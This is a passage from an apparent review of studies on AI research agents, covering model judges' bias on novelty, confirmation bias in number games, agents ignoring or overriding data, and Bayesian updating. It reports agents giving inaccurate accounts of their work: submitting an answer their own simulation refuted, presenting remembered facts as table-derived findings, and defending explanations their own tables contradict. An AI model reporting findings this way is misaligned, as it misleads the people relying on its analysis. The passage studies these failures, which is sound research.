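Five of the six were less accurate when AI had written the weaker idea. These results depend on the assumption that every AI-written idea was less novel than its partner. A computer science professor who didn't know the source of the ideas checked 30 pairs, including 25 that Claude Opus 4.6 had got wrong, and chose the human idea every time.

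But the bias disappeared when models judged ideas one at a time. The published scores imply that Claude Opus 4.6 labelled 32 of the 145 disputed human ideas as novel, but only 4 of the 154 AI-written ones. GPT-5.4 labelled 10 of the human ideas as novel and none of the AI-written ones. A likely reason for the difference is that GPT-5.4 also rejected more than half of the praised ideas, so in many pairs it may have been choosing between two ideas it judged unoriginal.

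Models sometimes overrate AI-written ideas relative to human ones. The risk seems greatest in pairwise comparisons, which Co-Scientist's tournament relies on.

### How wording and search change the verdict

Small changes to the prompt can matter more than the choice of model. Sternlicht and colleagues told GPT-5.4 that reviewers had found one idea in each pair novel and the other not, and asked which was which. It chose correctly in 93.5% of the pairs with AI-written ideas. When they asked only which idea was novel, without mentioning reviewers, it chose correctly in 40.9%. Its verdict changed on more than half of the pairs, so many of its verdicts must have been wrong under one prompt or the other, whatever the true answers are. On pairs of human ideas, the same change moved its accuracy by only about 7 points, so a developer who tested the model only on human ideas would miss most of the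 problem.

The standard prompt also warned judges not to reward haphazard combinations of known methods. Without the warnings, all six judges became 5 to 13 points less accurate on pairs with AI-written ideas, while their accuracy on human pairs changed little. AI-written ideas may therefore often seem new because they combine familiar parts in an unfamiliar way.

Searching the literature helped only some judges, and it can lead them to overrate or underrate novelty. One AI-written proposal was to model taste and smell using images, text and molecular structure. GPT-5.4 at first dismissed it as a broad mix of known components, but called it novel after reading five related abstracts, none of which covered the whole proposal. In another case, reviewers had praised a new combination of two mathematical tools for comparing distributions. GPT-5.4 agreed until it saw earlier papers on each tool,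 then dismissed the combination as a direct synthesis.

More searching didn't solve the problem. A judge built on GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.78 with unlimited searches, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.89 with five abstracts, at about a tenth of the cost.

### A system's own ideas

The results from The AI Scientist do not show that it favours its own ideas. It labelled its ten ideas as novel, but also the two that people had supplied. Beel and colleagues found that its automated reviewer recommended rejecting all seven papers the system produced. The reviewer also rejected nine of ten human-written papers, including four that a conference had accepted.

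Comparisons between models give little sign that they favour their own questions either. In Sinhahajari and colleagues' study of research questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Pro both judged questions from six models, including their own, and ranked GPT-5.5's highest. DeepSeek also chose Gemini's questions over the published ones slightly more often than it chose its own over them.

Sternlicht and colleagues paired ideas from Claude Opus 4.5 with ideas from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Under the standard prompt, Sonnet 4.5 chose the Opus idea in 38% of pairs, while the other five judges chose it in 59% to 66%. This gap may reflect ties rather than Sonnet 4.5 favouring its own ideas, because ties counted against the Opus idea and Sonnet 4.5 often gave ties in other tests. When the prompt asked which idea reviewers had judged novel, Sonnet 4.5 chose the Opus idea in 67% of pairs, more than any other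 judge.

In these comparisons, the judges saw each idea in a new prompt, without the reasoning that led to it. But The AI Scientist writes its novelty score along with the idea, so its own arguments for the idea may influence the score. A direct test would compare that score with the one the same model gives when it sees only the finished idea, then compare both with scores from experts who don't know where the idea came from. AI judges may also prefer their own style of writing, so the test should first put all ideas into the same format.

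## Do agents test their hypotheses and give them up when tests fail?

An experiment tests a hypothesis only if some possible result would count against it. In the classifier example, suppose the agent believes that blurring works because it makes the classifier rely on shapes. If the agent repeated the blurred training and accuracy rose again, the result would fit equally well with the rival explanation that any distortion helps. To distinguish between the two explanations, the agent could distort the photographs in a way that hides shapes, such as bending the outlines of the objects. If accuracy rose just as much, that would be evidence against the shape explanation.

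An agent can fail to test its hypothesis, or it can run a test and ignore the result when the hypothesis fails. Since 1960, psychologists have used a number game to study how people choose tests, and researchers now also give the game to language models.

### The 2-4-6 task

In *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, Wason (1960) told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fit a simple rule. The students had to discover the rule by proposing other sets of three numbers, and Wason told them each time whether the set fit. They wrote down a reason for each set and announced a rule only when they felt highly confident.

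The most common wrong answer was that the numbers go up by two. A student with this idea might try 6, 8, 10; then 20, 22, 24; then 1, 3, 5. The answer is yes each time, and the student grows more confident. But the actual rule was "any three numbers in increasing order". Every set that goes up by two is in increasing order, so the answer to these tests could only be yes. The student needed to try a set that doesn't go up by two, such as 2, 4, 7. The answer would still be yes, which would prove the idea wrong.

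Only six students got the rule right on their first announcement, while 22 announced a wrong rule first and one never announced any. For each student, Wason divided the number of sets that were incompatible with the student's stated reasons by the number that were compatible. This ratio averaged 1.79 for the six who were right first time and 0.24 for the 22 who were wrong. The six also tried more sets before announcing a rule, an average of 8.0 compared with 3.7 for the 22. Students did not always drop a rule after learning it was wrong. In 16 of 31 cases, the next set they tried still fit the rule Wason had just rejected.

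### When positive tests are the better choice

Klayman and Ha argued in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing* (1987) that psychologists had misread this behaviour. In their terms, a positive test tries a case that should fit the hypothesis, and a negative test tries one that should not. People prefer positive tests, but this doesn't mean they are avoiding refutation. In Wason's game, only negative tests could refute the obvious guesses, because he had deliberately chosen a rule much broader than those guesses.

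The reverse is true when the rule is narrower than the guess. If the guess is still "goes up by two" but the true rule is "consecutive even numbers", the positive test 1, 3, 5 gets a no and refutes the guess. No negative test could refute it, because any set that breaks the guess also breaks the rule. If the guess and the rule only partly overlap, as with "three even numbers", either kind of test can refute the guess.

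A tester doesn't know which of these situations applies, but can often estimate which kind of test is more likely to expose an error. Let t be the share of all cases that fit the true rule, and h the share that fit the hypothesis. Let z⁺ be the chance that a positive test refutes the hypothesis, and z⁻ the chance that a negative test does. Then

z⁺ = 1 − t/h + z⁻ × (1 − h)/h.

If the hypothesis covers about the right share of cases (h is close to t), this becomes z⁺ = z⁻ × (1 − t)/t. Positive tests are then more likely than negative tests to refute the hypothesis whenever t is below one half.

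For example, suppose 10 people in 1,000 have a disease. A doctor's hypothesis about its causes picks out 10 people, of whom five have it. Examining one of these 10 has a 50% chance of showing that the hypothesis is wrong. Examining one of the other 990 has about a 0.5% chance, because only five of them are ill.

Research is often like this, since most changes to a classifier do not improve it. An agent that mainly tries changes it expects to work is therefore not necessarily biased. This approach becomes a problem when the agent's explanation is too narrow. In the example of blurring and shapes, testing more blurring will never reveal that other distortions work too.

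### Language models play the game

Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) adapted Wason's game for language models in *Failing to Falsify*. Each game starts with three whole numbers that fit four rules, one of which is the hidden rule. For example, 79, 43, 31 fits "all prime numbers", "non-increasing", "all positive" and "contains a prime". In each of 45 rounds, the model states its current guess, proposes three numbers and learns whether they fit the hidden rule. It gets no feedback on its guesses, and it succeeds if any of them is right.

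The measure of confirmation bias, which follows Wason's, is the number of tests that do not fit the model's current guess divided by the number that fit it, counted up to the first correct guess. A lower ratio means more positive testing. One language model judged whether guesses were correct, and another turned each guess into a short program that checked the proposed numbers. A person reviewed 400 of these decisions and disagreed with five.

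Jhaveri and colleagues tested eight models on 80 games each. They ran three models both with and without a reasoning step before each answer, which makes eleven configurations. All eleven ran more positive tests than negative ones, with negative-to-positive ratios from 0.14 to 0.72, and they solved between 6% and 73% of the games. Across models and prompts, those with higher ratios tended to solve more games.

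The experimenters then tried two prompts based on research with people. "Think-in-Opposites" tells the model to pick a feature of the example and test numbers with the opposite feature. "Dual-Goal" asks for two rules, one for sets called DAX, which fit the hidden rule, and one for sets called MED, which don't. The feedback is then "DAX" or "MED" rather than yes or no. The six configurations with reasoning performed as follows:

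| Model | Success: standard | Success: Opposites | Success: Dual-Goal | Ratio: standard | Ratio: Opposites | Ratio: Dual-Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 21% | 36% | 40% | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3-14B | 34% | 48% | 58% | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.40 |
| Qwen3-32B | 41% | 61% | 60% | 0.14 | 0.54 | 0.77 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 35% | 46% | 50% | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| QwQ-32B | 50% | 59% | 58% | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.81 |
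| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 78% | 78% | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.77 |

The paper's headline result, that the prompts raised success from 42% to 56% on average, holds only for the configurations with reasoning. Without reasoning, Think-in-Opposites raised success by about 6 points and Dual-Goal lowered it by about 6, and neither reliably changed the ratio.

### Did less confirmation bias cause the improvement?

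The prompts clearly helped models that reason before answering. It is less certain that they did so by reducing confirmation bias, because success did not always rise with the ratio. Letting Qwen3-32B reason raised its success from 33% to 41%, but its ratio fell from 0.50 to 0.14. Think-in-Opposites raised QwQ-32B's success by 9 points but barely changed its ratio.

Another experiment suggests that the game is difficult partly because the models have to think of the right rule. Jhaveri and colleagues gave the three Qwen3 models a list of possible rules, all described as equally likely, and allowed only four tests per game. Think-in-Opposites roughly doubled the ratio for the two larger models, from 0.87 to 1.91 and from 1.00 to 2.05, but success stayed at 79% for one and rose only from 77% to 79% for the other. The smallest model improved more, from 69% to 78%. In the original game, unusual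 tests may have helped mainly by giving the models new ideas about what the rule could be.

Dual-Goal may also have raised the ratio by giving the models a second rule to check, without making them any more inclined to look for their own mistakes. Klayman and Ha describe an earlier experiment in which people who played Wason's game with the DAX and MED labels solved it far more often than usual, although they made even fewer negative tests. They treated DAX and MED as two hypotheses and ran positive tests of both. In the language-model version, a positive test of the MED rule counts as incompatible with the DAX rule, so models that did the same would have a higher ratio.

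The ratio also counts every positive test as a sign of bias, even when it is the best test available. Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge this problem but say that their hidden rules are generally broad. However, three of the 16 rules in the test games (all prime, all cubes, and all ending in 1) each fit fewer than 1% of possible sets. If a model guesses "descending" when the rule is "all prime", almost any positive test will refute the guess. A later benchmark, *FALSIFYBENCH* (2026), uses hidden semantic properties instead of number rules, and sets out which results would refute a guess for each way the guess and the true rule can overlap. Researchers can therefore check whether a model chose a useful test, rather than just a negative one.

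### Training the habit

A prompt has to be included every time, so Jhaveri and colleagues also tried to train the behaviour into the models. They collected the tests that a model proposed with the Think-in-Opposites prompt and trained the same model to propose such tests with the standard prompt. Qwen3-32B then solved 64% of new games, up from 41% before training and slightly more than it had solved with Think-in-Opposites. Its ratio rose from 0.14 to 0.33.

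The training carried over to another game, in which the model has to work out which objects switch on a machine and by what rule. Qwen3-32B improved from 57% to 77%. The smaller Qwen3-8B went from 32% to 34%, which could be chance.

Training improved Qwen3-8B's ability to correct its answers to difficult mathematics problems. With up to five retries, the trained version solved 60% of the problems in one competition set, compared with 33% for the original. But the model received a message each time its answer was wrong. The result shows that the trained model was better at finding a new approach after a failure, but not that it was better at detecting its own errors.

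### Following the evidence through a longer investigation

The number game has only one kind of test and gives a clear answer every time. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, studied agents on more realistic work. They ran GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open model GPT-OSS-120B more than 25,000 times in eight scientific domains:

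- Four consist mainly of routine workflows: simulating molecules, building models of surfaces, training a program to predict material properties, and operating an atomic force microscope.
- Three require the agent to form and test hypotheses: identifying a molecule from its spectra, identifying dissolved metals by adding reagents, and working out a hidden circuit from resistance measurements.
- Planning the synthesis of a chemical falls in between.

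The best agents got nearly full marks on some workflows when they had detailed guidance, but no agent reached 60% on the broadest versions of the molecule and metal tasks.

To study how the agents reasoned, the experimenters had Claude Sonnet 4.5 annotate a sample of trace logs. It labelled each message with a category such as hypothesis, test, evidence, judgment or commitment to an answer. All tool results counted as evidence. It then linked the labelled items to show, for example, that a test addressed a hypothesis or that evidence contradicted one. The experimenters searched the resulting diagrams for predefined patterns. For instance, they counted evidence as ignored if it had no link to any later reasoning, and a hypothesis as untested if it had no link to a test.

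| Pattern | Share of traces |
|---|---|
| The agent never updates a belief | 71% |
| The agent ignores evidence | 68% |
| The agent leaves a hypothesis untested | 53% |
| Evidence against a belief leads the agent to revise it | 26% |
| The agent checks one hypothesis with several independent tests | 7% |

In one case, an agent obtained a list of 20 candidate molecules that included the right one, then guessed at structures without using the list. In another, an agent simulated the spectrum of its favoured molecule and found a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the measured spectrum showed three. It wrote "So this isn't isopropyl ester", then submitted the isopropyl ester as its answer anyway, reasoning that simulations can be wrong.

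Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that current agents can carry out scientific workflows but do not reason scientifically. The percentages support this less strongly than they first appear to. According to the appendix, they come from 626 annotated traces rather than all 25,000 runs, and all of those traces used a scaffold that has the agent write out its reasoning.

### What counts as ignoring evidence

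The 68% is the share of traces in which an agent ignored any evidence, not the share of evidence ignored. A single unused result is enough to count a trace. If an agent overlooked 5% of its results at random, a trace with 20 results would have a 64% chance of containing at least one overlooked result. Agents that gather more evidence will therefore look worse on this measure. In the paper's breakdown by model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which performed best and tended to make the most tool calls, ignored evidence in 81% of traces, compared with 35% for GPT-OSS-120B.

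The annotation could also have inflated the figure. Claude was instructed to leave out a link if it was unsure, and evidence counts as ignored when a link is missing. Claude also read the traces in windows of 20 messages, so it could have missed cases where an agent used a result much later. Experts who reviewed 25 traces agreed with 95.7% of the annotations, but they seem to have judged only the labels and links that were there, so their review would not show how many were missing.

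The differences between domains support the same conclusion. Agents ignored evidence in 82% of traces from routine workflows, 66% in synthesis planning and 60% in the hypothesis-driven tasks. Some workflow results, such as confirmation that a file has been saved, need no further thought. The rates are lower where evidence matters more, which counts against Ríos-García and colleagues' argument that agents reason the same way whatever the task requires. Even so, 60% is high for tasks that depend on interpreting evidence, and the two chemistry examples are real errors.

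The figures on revision have a similar problem. An agent whose first hypothesis is right has no reason to change it, so the 71% of traces without an update include some that needed none. To find out whether agents give up refuted hypotheses, one would have to look only at traces in which a refutation occurred. The breakdown by model allows a rough comparison:

| Model | Revised a belief after contrary evidence | Left a contradiction unresolved |
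|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 41% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 21% | 24% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 13% | 8% |

A trace can contain both patterns, so these numbers don't give a revision rate. Agents seem to have often revised their beliefs when the evidence went against them, but also often failed to. Even this is uncertain, because the text of the same appendix gives much lower figures for revision, 4% for Claude and 1% for GPT-4o.

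### Carelessness or bias?

The total share of evidence an agent ignores can't show whether it is careless or biased. Suppose half of its results support its hypothesis and half contradict it. A careless agent might ignore 30% of each kind, while a biased one might ignore 10% of the supporting results and 50% of the contradicting ones. Both would ignore 30% of the evidence in total. Ríos-García and colleagues do not report how often agents ignored each kind of result.

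The patterns closest to confirmation bias were rare. Depending on the model, agents committed to a hypothesis without any contradicting evidence in 6% to 13% of traces, and without testing it in 5% to 11%. Committing without contradicting evidence isn't always a fault, since an agent with a correct hypothesis may never find any. On these figures, carelessness was more common than one-sidedness, though the agent that submitted the isopropyl ester seemed to explain away a result it had correctly understood.

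Another experiment gives better evidence that agents stick with a mistaken line of reasoning. Ríos-García and colleagues started each new run by replaying all but the last step or two of a failed run, then let the agent continue. They used tasks that agents normally solved 20% to 80% of the time. In the molecule and metal tasks, the success rate fell to 12% or less. In the task of training a program to predict material properties, it stayed at 40% or more.

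The agents could have abandoned the earlier reasoning, but they rarely did so successfully. However, the replay repeated the failed run's experiments as well as its reasoning, which in the metal task could have left too little of the limited sample to work with. The molecule task has no such limit, so its result is more convincing. It still doesn't show that agents were defending a hypothesis, because they may have trusted what was already in their notes.

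### Is the model or the scaffold responsible?

Ríos-García and colleagues argue that poor reasoning comes from the model, so better scaffolds won't fix it. They gave each model separate quizzes on knowledge and reasoning in every domain, then used the scores, the task and the scaffold to predict task success. Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variance, the task environment and its scope for 30.1%, and the scaffold for 1.5%.

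The paper's abstract attributes the 41.4% to the model and calls the model the main determinant of both performance and behaviour, but the calculation covers only performance. Some separate evidence on behaviour comes from two experts who labelled 773 traces by hand. They found that most of the behaviours they recorded varied more between models than between scaffolds.

A share of variance also depends on what the experimenters chose to vary. The three models differed widely in ability, while the two scaffolds were nearly the same. Both ran a simple loop of model calls and tool results, differing mainly in how the agent wrote its tool calls. Neither required the agent to record its hypotheses or plan tests that could refute them. The 1.5% shows that choosing between these two scaffolds hardly matters, but it is weak evidence about scaffolds built to improve reasoning. In the number game,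 a few extra sentences of instruction raised reasoning models' success by 12 to 15 points, so procedure can matter on at least some tasks.

All the models in these two studies date from 2025 or earlier, and the more capable ones did better in some respects. Among the reasoning models, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest ratio under the standard prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.5 revised its beliefs more often than the other two models in its study. If that trend continues, newer agents will give up refuted hypotheses more readily. It is harder to predict whether they will overlook less of their evidence, because Claude also had the highest share of traces in which it left a result unused, though perhaps only because it collected more evidence.

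## Do agents follow the data when it contradicts what they already know?

An agent can answer a research question correctly without using its data. In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, Zhang and Li (2026) asked agents which of four genes had served as the marker for endothelial cells (the cells that line blood vessels) in human hamstring tendon. The correct answer is PECAM1, a well-known marker of these cells. Before one run, they deleted PECAM1 from the data file. The agent, which used Claude Opus 5.5, noticed that the gene was missing, chose it anyway as "the only option left", and received full marks on the benchmark.

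The same agent had looked like a careful analyst when it had the complete file. One correct run, even with its full trace log, can't show whether different data would have changed the agent's answer.

### Three versions of one dataset

Zhang and Li therefore ran the agents again on altered data. They used single-cell data, which record the activity of thousands of genes in individual cells. For each question they first preregistered a reference statistic that determines which answer the data support. In the PECAM1 question, this is a gene's average activity in endothelial cells minus its average in all other cells. They then made three new versions of each dataset:

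- **Evidence kept.** They shuffled the cells and genes and renamed the identifiers, which leaves the statistic unchanged.
- **Evidence withdrawn.** They removed what the statistic needs, for example by deleting PECAM1.
- **Evidence reversed.** They made the data support another option. In this case they swapped the values of PECAM1 with those of PAX7, a muscle stem cell marker, so that PAX7 appeared to mark endothelial cells.

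Zhang and Li recomputed the statistic on every file to confirm that each edit had worked. The agents received the same prompt each time and did not know about the edits. During development, one agent had discovered a swap because a compressed file still contained an old file name, so Zhang and Li ran every file, including the originals, through one program that removed such clues.

Their main measure is evidence-grounded accuracy (EGA). Let a(E), a(W) and a(R) be an agent's answers on the original, withdrawn and reversed data. Let c be the correct answer on the original data, and c′ the answer that the reversed data support. Then

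EGA = P[a(E) = c, and (a(W) ≠ a(E) or the agent says the data cannot decide), and a(R) = c′].

An agent therefore gets credit only if it answers correctly, reacts when the evidence is deleted, and follows the evidence when the evidence is reversed. On the PECAM1 question, all 16 runs were correct with the original data. Three also met the other two conditions, for an EGA of 3/16, or 19%. Two followed the reversal but did not react to the deletion, and eleven stayed with PECAM1 throughout.

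### Accuracy with and without the evidence

The questions came from BAISBench, a set of 193 multiple-choice questions based on published single-cell studies. A single statistic could decide only 22 of them, and the data did not support the official answer to four of those, which left 18. Biomni, a biomedical agent, ran once on each version, and the other agents ran three times.

| Agent | Accuracy with data | Accuracy without data | Followed reversed data | EGA |
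|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98% | 85% | 59% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 89% | 52% | 31% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87% | 74% | 72% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 100% | 81% | 65% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 94% | 80% | 63% | 35% |
| Biomni with Sonnet 5 | 100% | not tested | 67% | 39% |

The three Claude agents in the first rows averaged 95% accuracy with the data and 83% without any, but their EGA averaged only 41%. Random variation explains little of the gap, because shuffling the data changed their answers no more often than rerunning the agents did.

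About a fifth of the correct runs followed the reversed data but gave the original answer, without comment, when the evidence for it was missing. These agents may have used the data to rule out the other options, so the 41% does not mean that the agents recalled all their other answers. A similar share kept the original answer in both cases, as expected if they were relying on memory.

The answer format also lowered the scores. The questions had no option for insufficient data, so an agent whose data was missing a gene still had to choose an answer. When Zhang and Li added such an option, the Claude agents chose it in 57% of runs where the evidence had been withdrawn and never with the original data. The credit they earned for giving the original answer after the evidence was withdrawn fell from 77% to 31%.

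The reversed data are a better test because they do support one of the options. The Claude agents followed the data in 61% of runs and kept the original answer in 30%. These figures are imprecise because there were only 18 questions; the 95% interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 39% to 80%.

The wording of some questions may also have contributed. In the PECAM1 question, agents had to name the marker that "was used" in the tendon study. Editing the researchers' file doesn't change which marker they used, so an agent that read the question literally could correctly keep PECAM1 as its answer.

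Haiku 4.5, the least accurate agent, had the highest EGA, partly because it often switched to another answer when evidence was missing, without saying that anything was wrong. A stricter version of the measure requires agents to say explicitly that the data are inconclusive, and every agent scored between 17% and 28% on it.

### Hiding the names

If prior knowledge is what keeps agents from following the data, they should follow it more often when they can't tell which genes they are looking at. Zhang and Li tested this on ten of the questions by replacing every gene name with a meaningless code in both the data and the text. The Claude agents' results changed as follows:

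| | Real gene names | Codes |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without data | 87% | 27% |
| Accuracy with data | 94% | 91% |
| Followed reversed data | 58% | 93% |
| EGA | 39% | 69% |

The agents could analyse the data, since their accuracy hardly fell when they had to rely on it. They also followed reversed evidence far more often. The GPT agents changed in the same way. Results from four synthetic genetics problems, whose answers no model could have memorised, support the same conclusion. On these problems, the Claude agents' answers changed correctly with the data in 53% of cases, about as often as two runs on identical data agreed (47%).

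Across all 18 questions, the Claude agents followed reversed data in 62% of runs where they had known the answer without data and in 57% of runs where they had not. If prior knowledge alone explained whether they followed the data, the first figure should be lower. The comparison is weak, however, because it mixes different questions, and a correct guess doesn't always reflect a firm belief.

*Epistemic Blinding* (Cuccarese, 2026) hid gene names in a more open-ended task. For each of four cancers, Claude received a table of 100 genes and was told to rank the 20 best drug targets using only the numbers in the table. Hiding the names changed 16% of the top 20 on average, although some of that may be ordinary variation between runs. Claude found the same number of targets with approved drugs whether or not it saw the names.

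Claude's explanations show more directly where the rankings came from. When gene names were visible, Claude ranked the cancer gene KRAS first for colorectal cancer and cited its "proven therapeutic tractability", meaning that drugs against it already work. The table did not include that information. When the names were hidden, Claude ranked the same gene fifth and cited only its numbers. The information about drugs is true and relevant to choosing a target, but Claude was instructed to use only the table.

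### Changing the laws of physics

An agent may remember the known answers to biology questions, so another approach is to invent a world in which the familiar answer is wrong. Chauhan (2026), in *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?*, built pairs of simulated worlds, one with a standard physical law and one with a slightly altered version. For example, gravity normally weakens with the square of distance, but in the altered world it weakens with distance to the power 2.3. An agent running in Claude Code saw a table of observations with neutral variable names and had to report the law.

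Chauhan scored each law in two ways. A program used it to predict how the motion would continue and what would happen from a new starting point. A separate check compared its form with the true law. The results in the main altered worlds were:

| Altered law | Predicted well | Found the altered law |
|---|---|---|
| Spring force grows with stretch to the power 1.3 instead of 1 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
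| Gravity weakens with distance to the power 2.3 instead of 2 | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Drag grows with speed to the power 1.6 instead of 1 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Pendulum with an extra term for large swings | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 |

In the gravity world, the agent usually gave up the familiar law, but most of its predictions still failed, perhaps because small errors grow over many orbits. In the drag world, it usually missed the altered law but still predicted well. In one drag run, the agent's fit gave a power of about 1.54, but it reported the familiar power of 1 because that was simpler.

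These results don't measure how strongly prior knowledge interferes. Chauhan planned 60 runs but had graded only 22, and only two of those used standard laws, so there is almost nothing to compare the altered worlds with. The check on whether the observations could distinguish the laws was also unfinished. In the drag world, the observations may have distinguished them only weakly, since the wrong law predicted new motion to within the 10% tolerance. In that case, choosing the simpler law is defensible, provided the agent also reports the better-fitting alternative.

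Agents still struggle when they know the laws may be unfamiliar. In *DiscoverPhysics*, Wiemann, Smith and colleagues (2026) told agents that the physics might differ from our own and let them run experiments in 22 simulated worlds. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, solved 26% of the worlds in one attempt and half of them within five. GPT-5.5 made the most accurate predictions, but its explanations stopped improving after about four rounds of experiments. The researchers suspect that it settled on a law early and then only adjusted the numbers in it.

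Without that warning, an agent first has to notice that something is odd. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) put 12 models in simulated rooms with balls and boxes and invited them to explore. Fourteen of the rooms had one altered physical law. GPT-6 Astra identified the law and supported it with experiments in 16.7% of its runs, and the other 11 models never did. In one room, Gemini 3.7 Flash saw a ball start moving unexpectedly but carried on with its planned tests. GPT-6 Astra saw the same thing, postponed its plan and found the law. GPT-6 Astra's success rate rose to 28.6% when the prompt included the task of finding a law, a warning that the physics might be altered, and a clue.

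The models also made the opposite mistake. An AI judge rejected 36.1% of the reports from a room with ordinary physics, either for claiming an altered law or for explaining ordinary events without enough evidence. DeepSeek-Flash, for example, claimed that a grey floor tile had lower friction because a ball had travelled farther on it, but the ball was already moving before each push. Relying too much on familiar physics would rarely lead a model to invent new laws, so at least some of these errors come from poor experiments.

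### A right result with a wrong explanation

An agent can also reject a false belief and then defend a new one just as badly. In *Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Eulig (2026) gave agents a simulated light detector buried in ice and asked them to find a way to distinguish two kinds of particle, muons and electrons, using the arrival times of the light. One reliable method is to measure the share of an event's light that arrives within a nanosecond of the first flash. This share is higher for muons.

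In five runs, the prompt included the false claim that electrons have the higher share. In all five, Claude Opus 4.6 computed the shares, found the opposite and said so. This is good evidence that agents can reject a false claim when they have to calculate the number that refutes it.

One of those five runs then made another error. The agent chose a different measure, the spread of arrival times, and said that the muon's path produces a spread of 10 to 15 nanoseconds. In its own table, the spread for muons at the closest distance was 6.73 nanoseconds, barely more than the 6.52 for electrons. The measure did separate the particles farther away, so the result was partly right even though the explanation was wrong.

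Eulig found this pattern in 4 of 20 runs with Claude Opus 4.6 and 3 of 8 with two Gemini 2.5 models. Four of these seven cases are more serious because the agent's own table contradicted its explanation. In the other three, the agents measured early light relative to each event's total duration, which made electrons appear to have more of it. A fixed one-nanosecond window would have shown the reverse, but none of these agents calculated that number, so they never saw the contrary result.

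Eulig suggests using an agent's explanation to predict the result in a condition the agent did not use as support, then checking the prediction against the data. This would have caught the four cases with contradictory tables, though Eulig designed the check after seeing them. The study covers one simulation, and Eulig alone decided which runs fit the pattern.

### When keeping the old belief is rational

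The main objection to all these tests is that a good scientist shouldn't always follow the data. If one file appears to show that a textbook fact is wrong, the file may well be at fault. Bayes' rule makes this precise:

odds after the data = odds before the data × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the data if the old belief is true, divided by the probability of the data if the rival belief is true. Suppose an agent starts with odds of 999 to 1 in favour of the old belief, and the data are 100 times more likely under the rival. The likelihood ratio is then 1/100, and multiplying the starting odds by it gives new odds of about 10 to 1. The old belief still has a probability of about 91%, so the agent should keep it but with less confidence.

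A second, independent dataset of the same strength would reduce the odds of the old belief to about 1 to 10, a probability of 9%, and the agent should then switch. More data from the same source may not have this effect. If one file in 100 contained a labelling error that produced exactly this pattern, the file could never favour the rival by more than about 100 to 1, however many cells it contained.

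One of Zhang and Li's runs fits this reasoning well. They had moved the values of RHO, the gene for a light-sensitive protein in the eye's rod cells, to the cone cells. Claude Sonnet 5 found the gene highest in cones, concluded that its column "looks mis-annotated" and answered rods. The agent was right to distrust the file, but EGA counts the run as a failure. Rational doubt could also explain much of the effect of hiding gene names. An agent has reason to suspect an error when a muscle stem cell gene is active in blood vessels, but only if it can see which gene it is.

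Some evidence suggests that models combine prior knowledge and data sensibly. In *Variable names provide priors*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked five models to predict quantities such as how far a beam bends, which depends much more on its depth than on its width. They then gave the models examples in which the two roles were reversed. They scored predictions from +1 (following the names) to −1 (following the reversed examples). After five reversed examples, the typical score was −0.24 when the inputs had meaningful names and −0.86 when they did not. As the number of reversed examples increased to 20, the influence of the names declined towards zero. For four of the five models, the pattern was consistent with Bayes' rule.

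The variable names were also useful. On 20 real datasets, models given only five examples predicted much better when they could see the correct names. An agent that ignored its prior knowledge would lose this advantage.

But Bayes' rule determines only how far to move from a starting belief, and the models' starting beliefs differed widely. On a scale from 0 (names have no influence) to 1 (examples have no influence), the names' weight ranged from 0.04 for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 0.81 for Gemini 3 Flash. Ma and colleagues warn that a strong prior may lead a model to discount new observations, which in science are often few and at odds with established knowledge.

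Other tests show larger departures from Bayes' rule. All the models in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) changed their beliefs less than the rule requires, though larger models were more consistent with it. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found that models generally violated the rule when they answered without reasoning, but came close to it when they could reason and run code. In their main test of updating, models classified proteins in an invented world and were given the starting probabilities. The results show that models can do the calculation, which is easier than deciding how much to trust a textbook or a data file during a research project.

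The Bayesian defence probably doesn't cover all of Zhang and Li's results. In most runs where an agent kept the original answer after a reversal, it never mentioned a conflict, though an agent that had weighed the data against its prior knowledge would have had a reason to. Agents also followed the data in only 67% of runs where the reversal looked biologically ordinary, such as a change in the proportions of different cells. Such data give little reason to suspect an error, although the agents may have remembered the published finding.

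### What remains a fault

Even when an agent is right to keep its old belief, it should separate what the data show from what it believes overall. The agent that answered rods did this, writing that its answer came "from known biology, not from the RHO data". When a form asked agents directly how well the data supported their answer, they rarely misreported their evidence. Only 13% of the runs that kept the original answer after a reversal claimed that the data fully supported their answer, compared with 84% of those that followed the reversal. The benchmark did not score these responses, and AI judges also tended to reward the original answer.

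The KRAS example is worse, because Claude presented a remembered fact as a reason in an analysis that was supposed to use only the table. A reader who already knows that fact may count it twice. If a reader starts at 999 to 1 in favour of a belief, and a dataset favours the rival belief 100 to 1, an honest report would bring the reader's odds down to about 10 to 1. If the agent instead reports the old belief as a finding, and the reader treats that as evidence of 100 to 1 in its favour, the odds rise to 99,900 to 1. Those odds are 10,000 times too high, and the reader doesn't learn that the data favoured the rival.

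Agents also need to combine contrary results across studies. In the example above, two independent datasets are enough to overturn the belief, but an agent that starts each project at 999 to 1, with no record of earlier anomalies, will dismiss each contrary dataset. Ten such agents, each with a different contrary dataset, could all keep the old belief, and each decision would be reasonable if that agent's dataset were the only one. If the agents recorded the anomalies, a later agent or a human reader could combine them.

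## Can a stated belief or a user's wish change an agent's findings?

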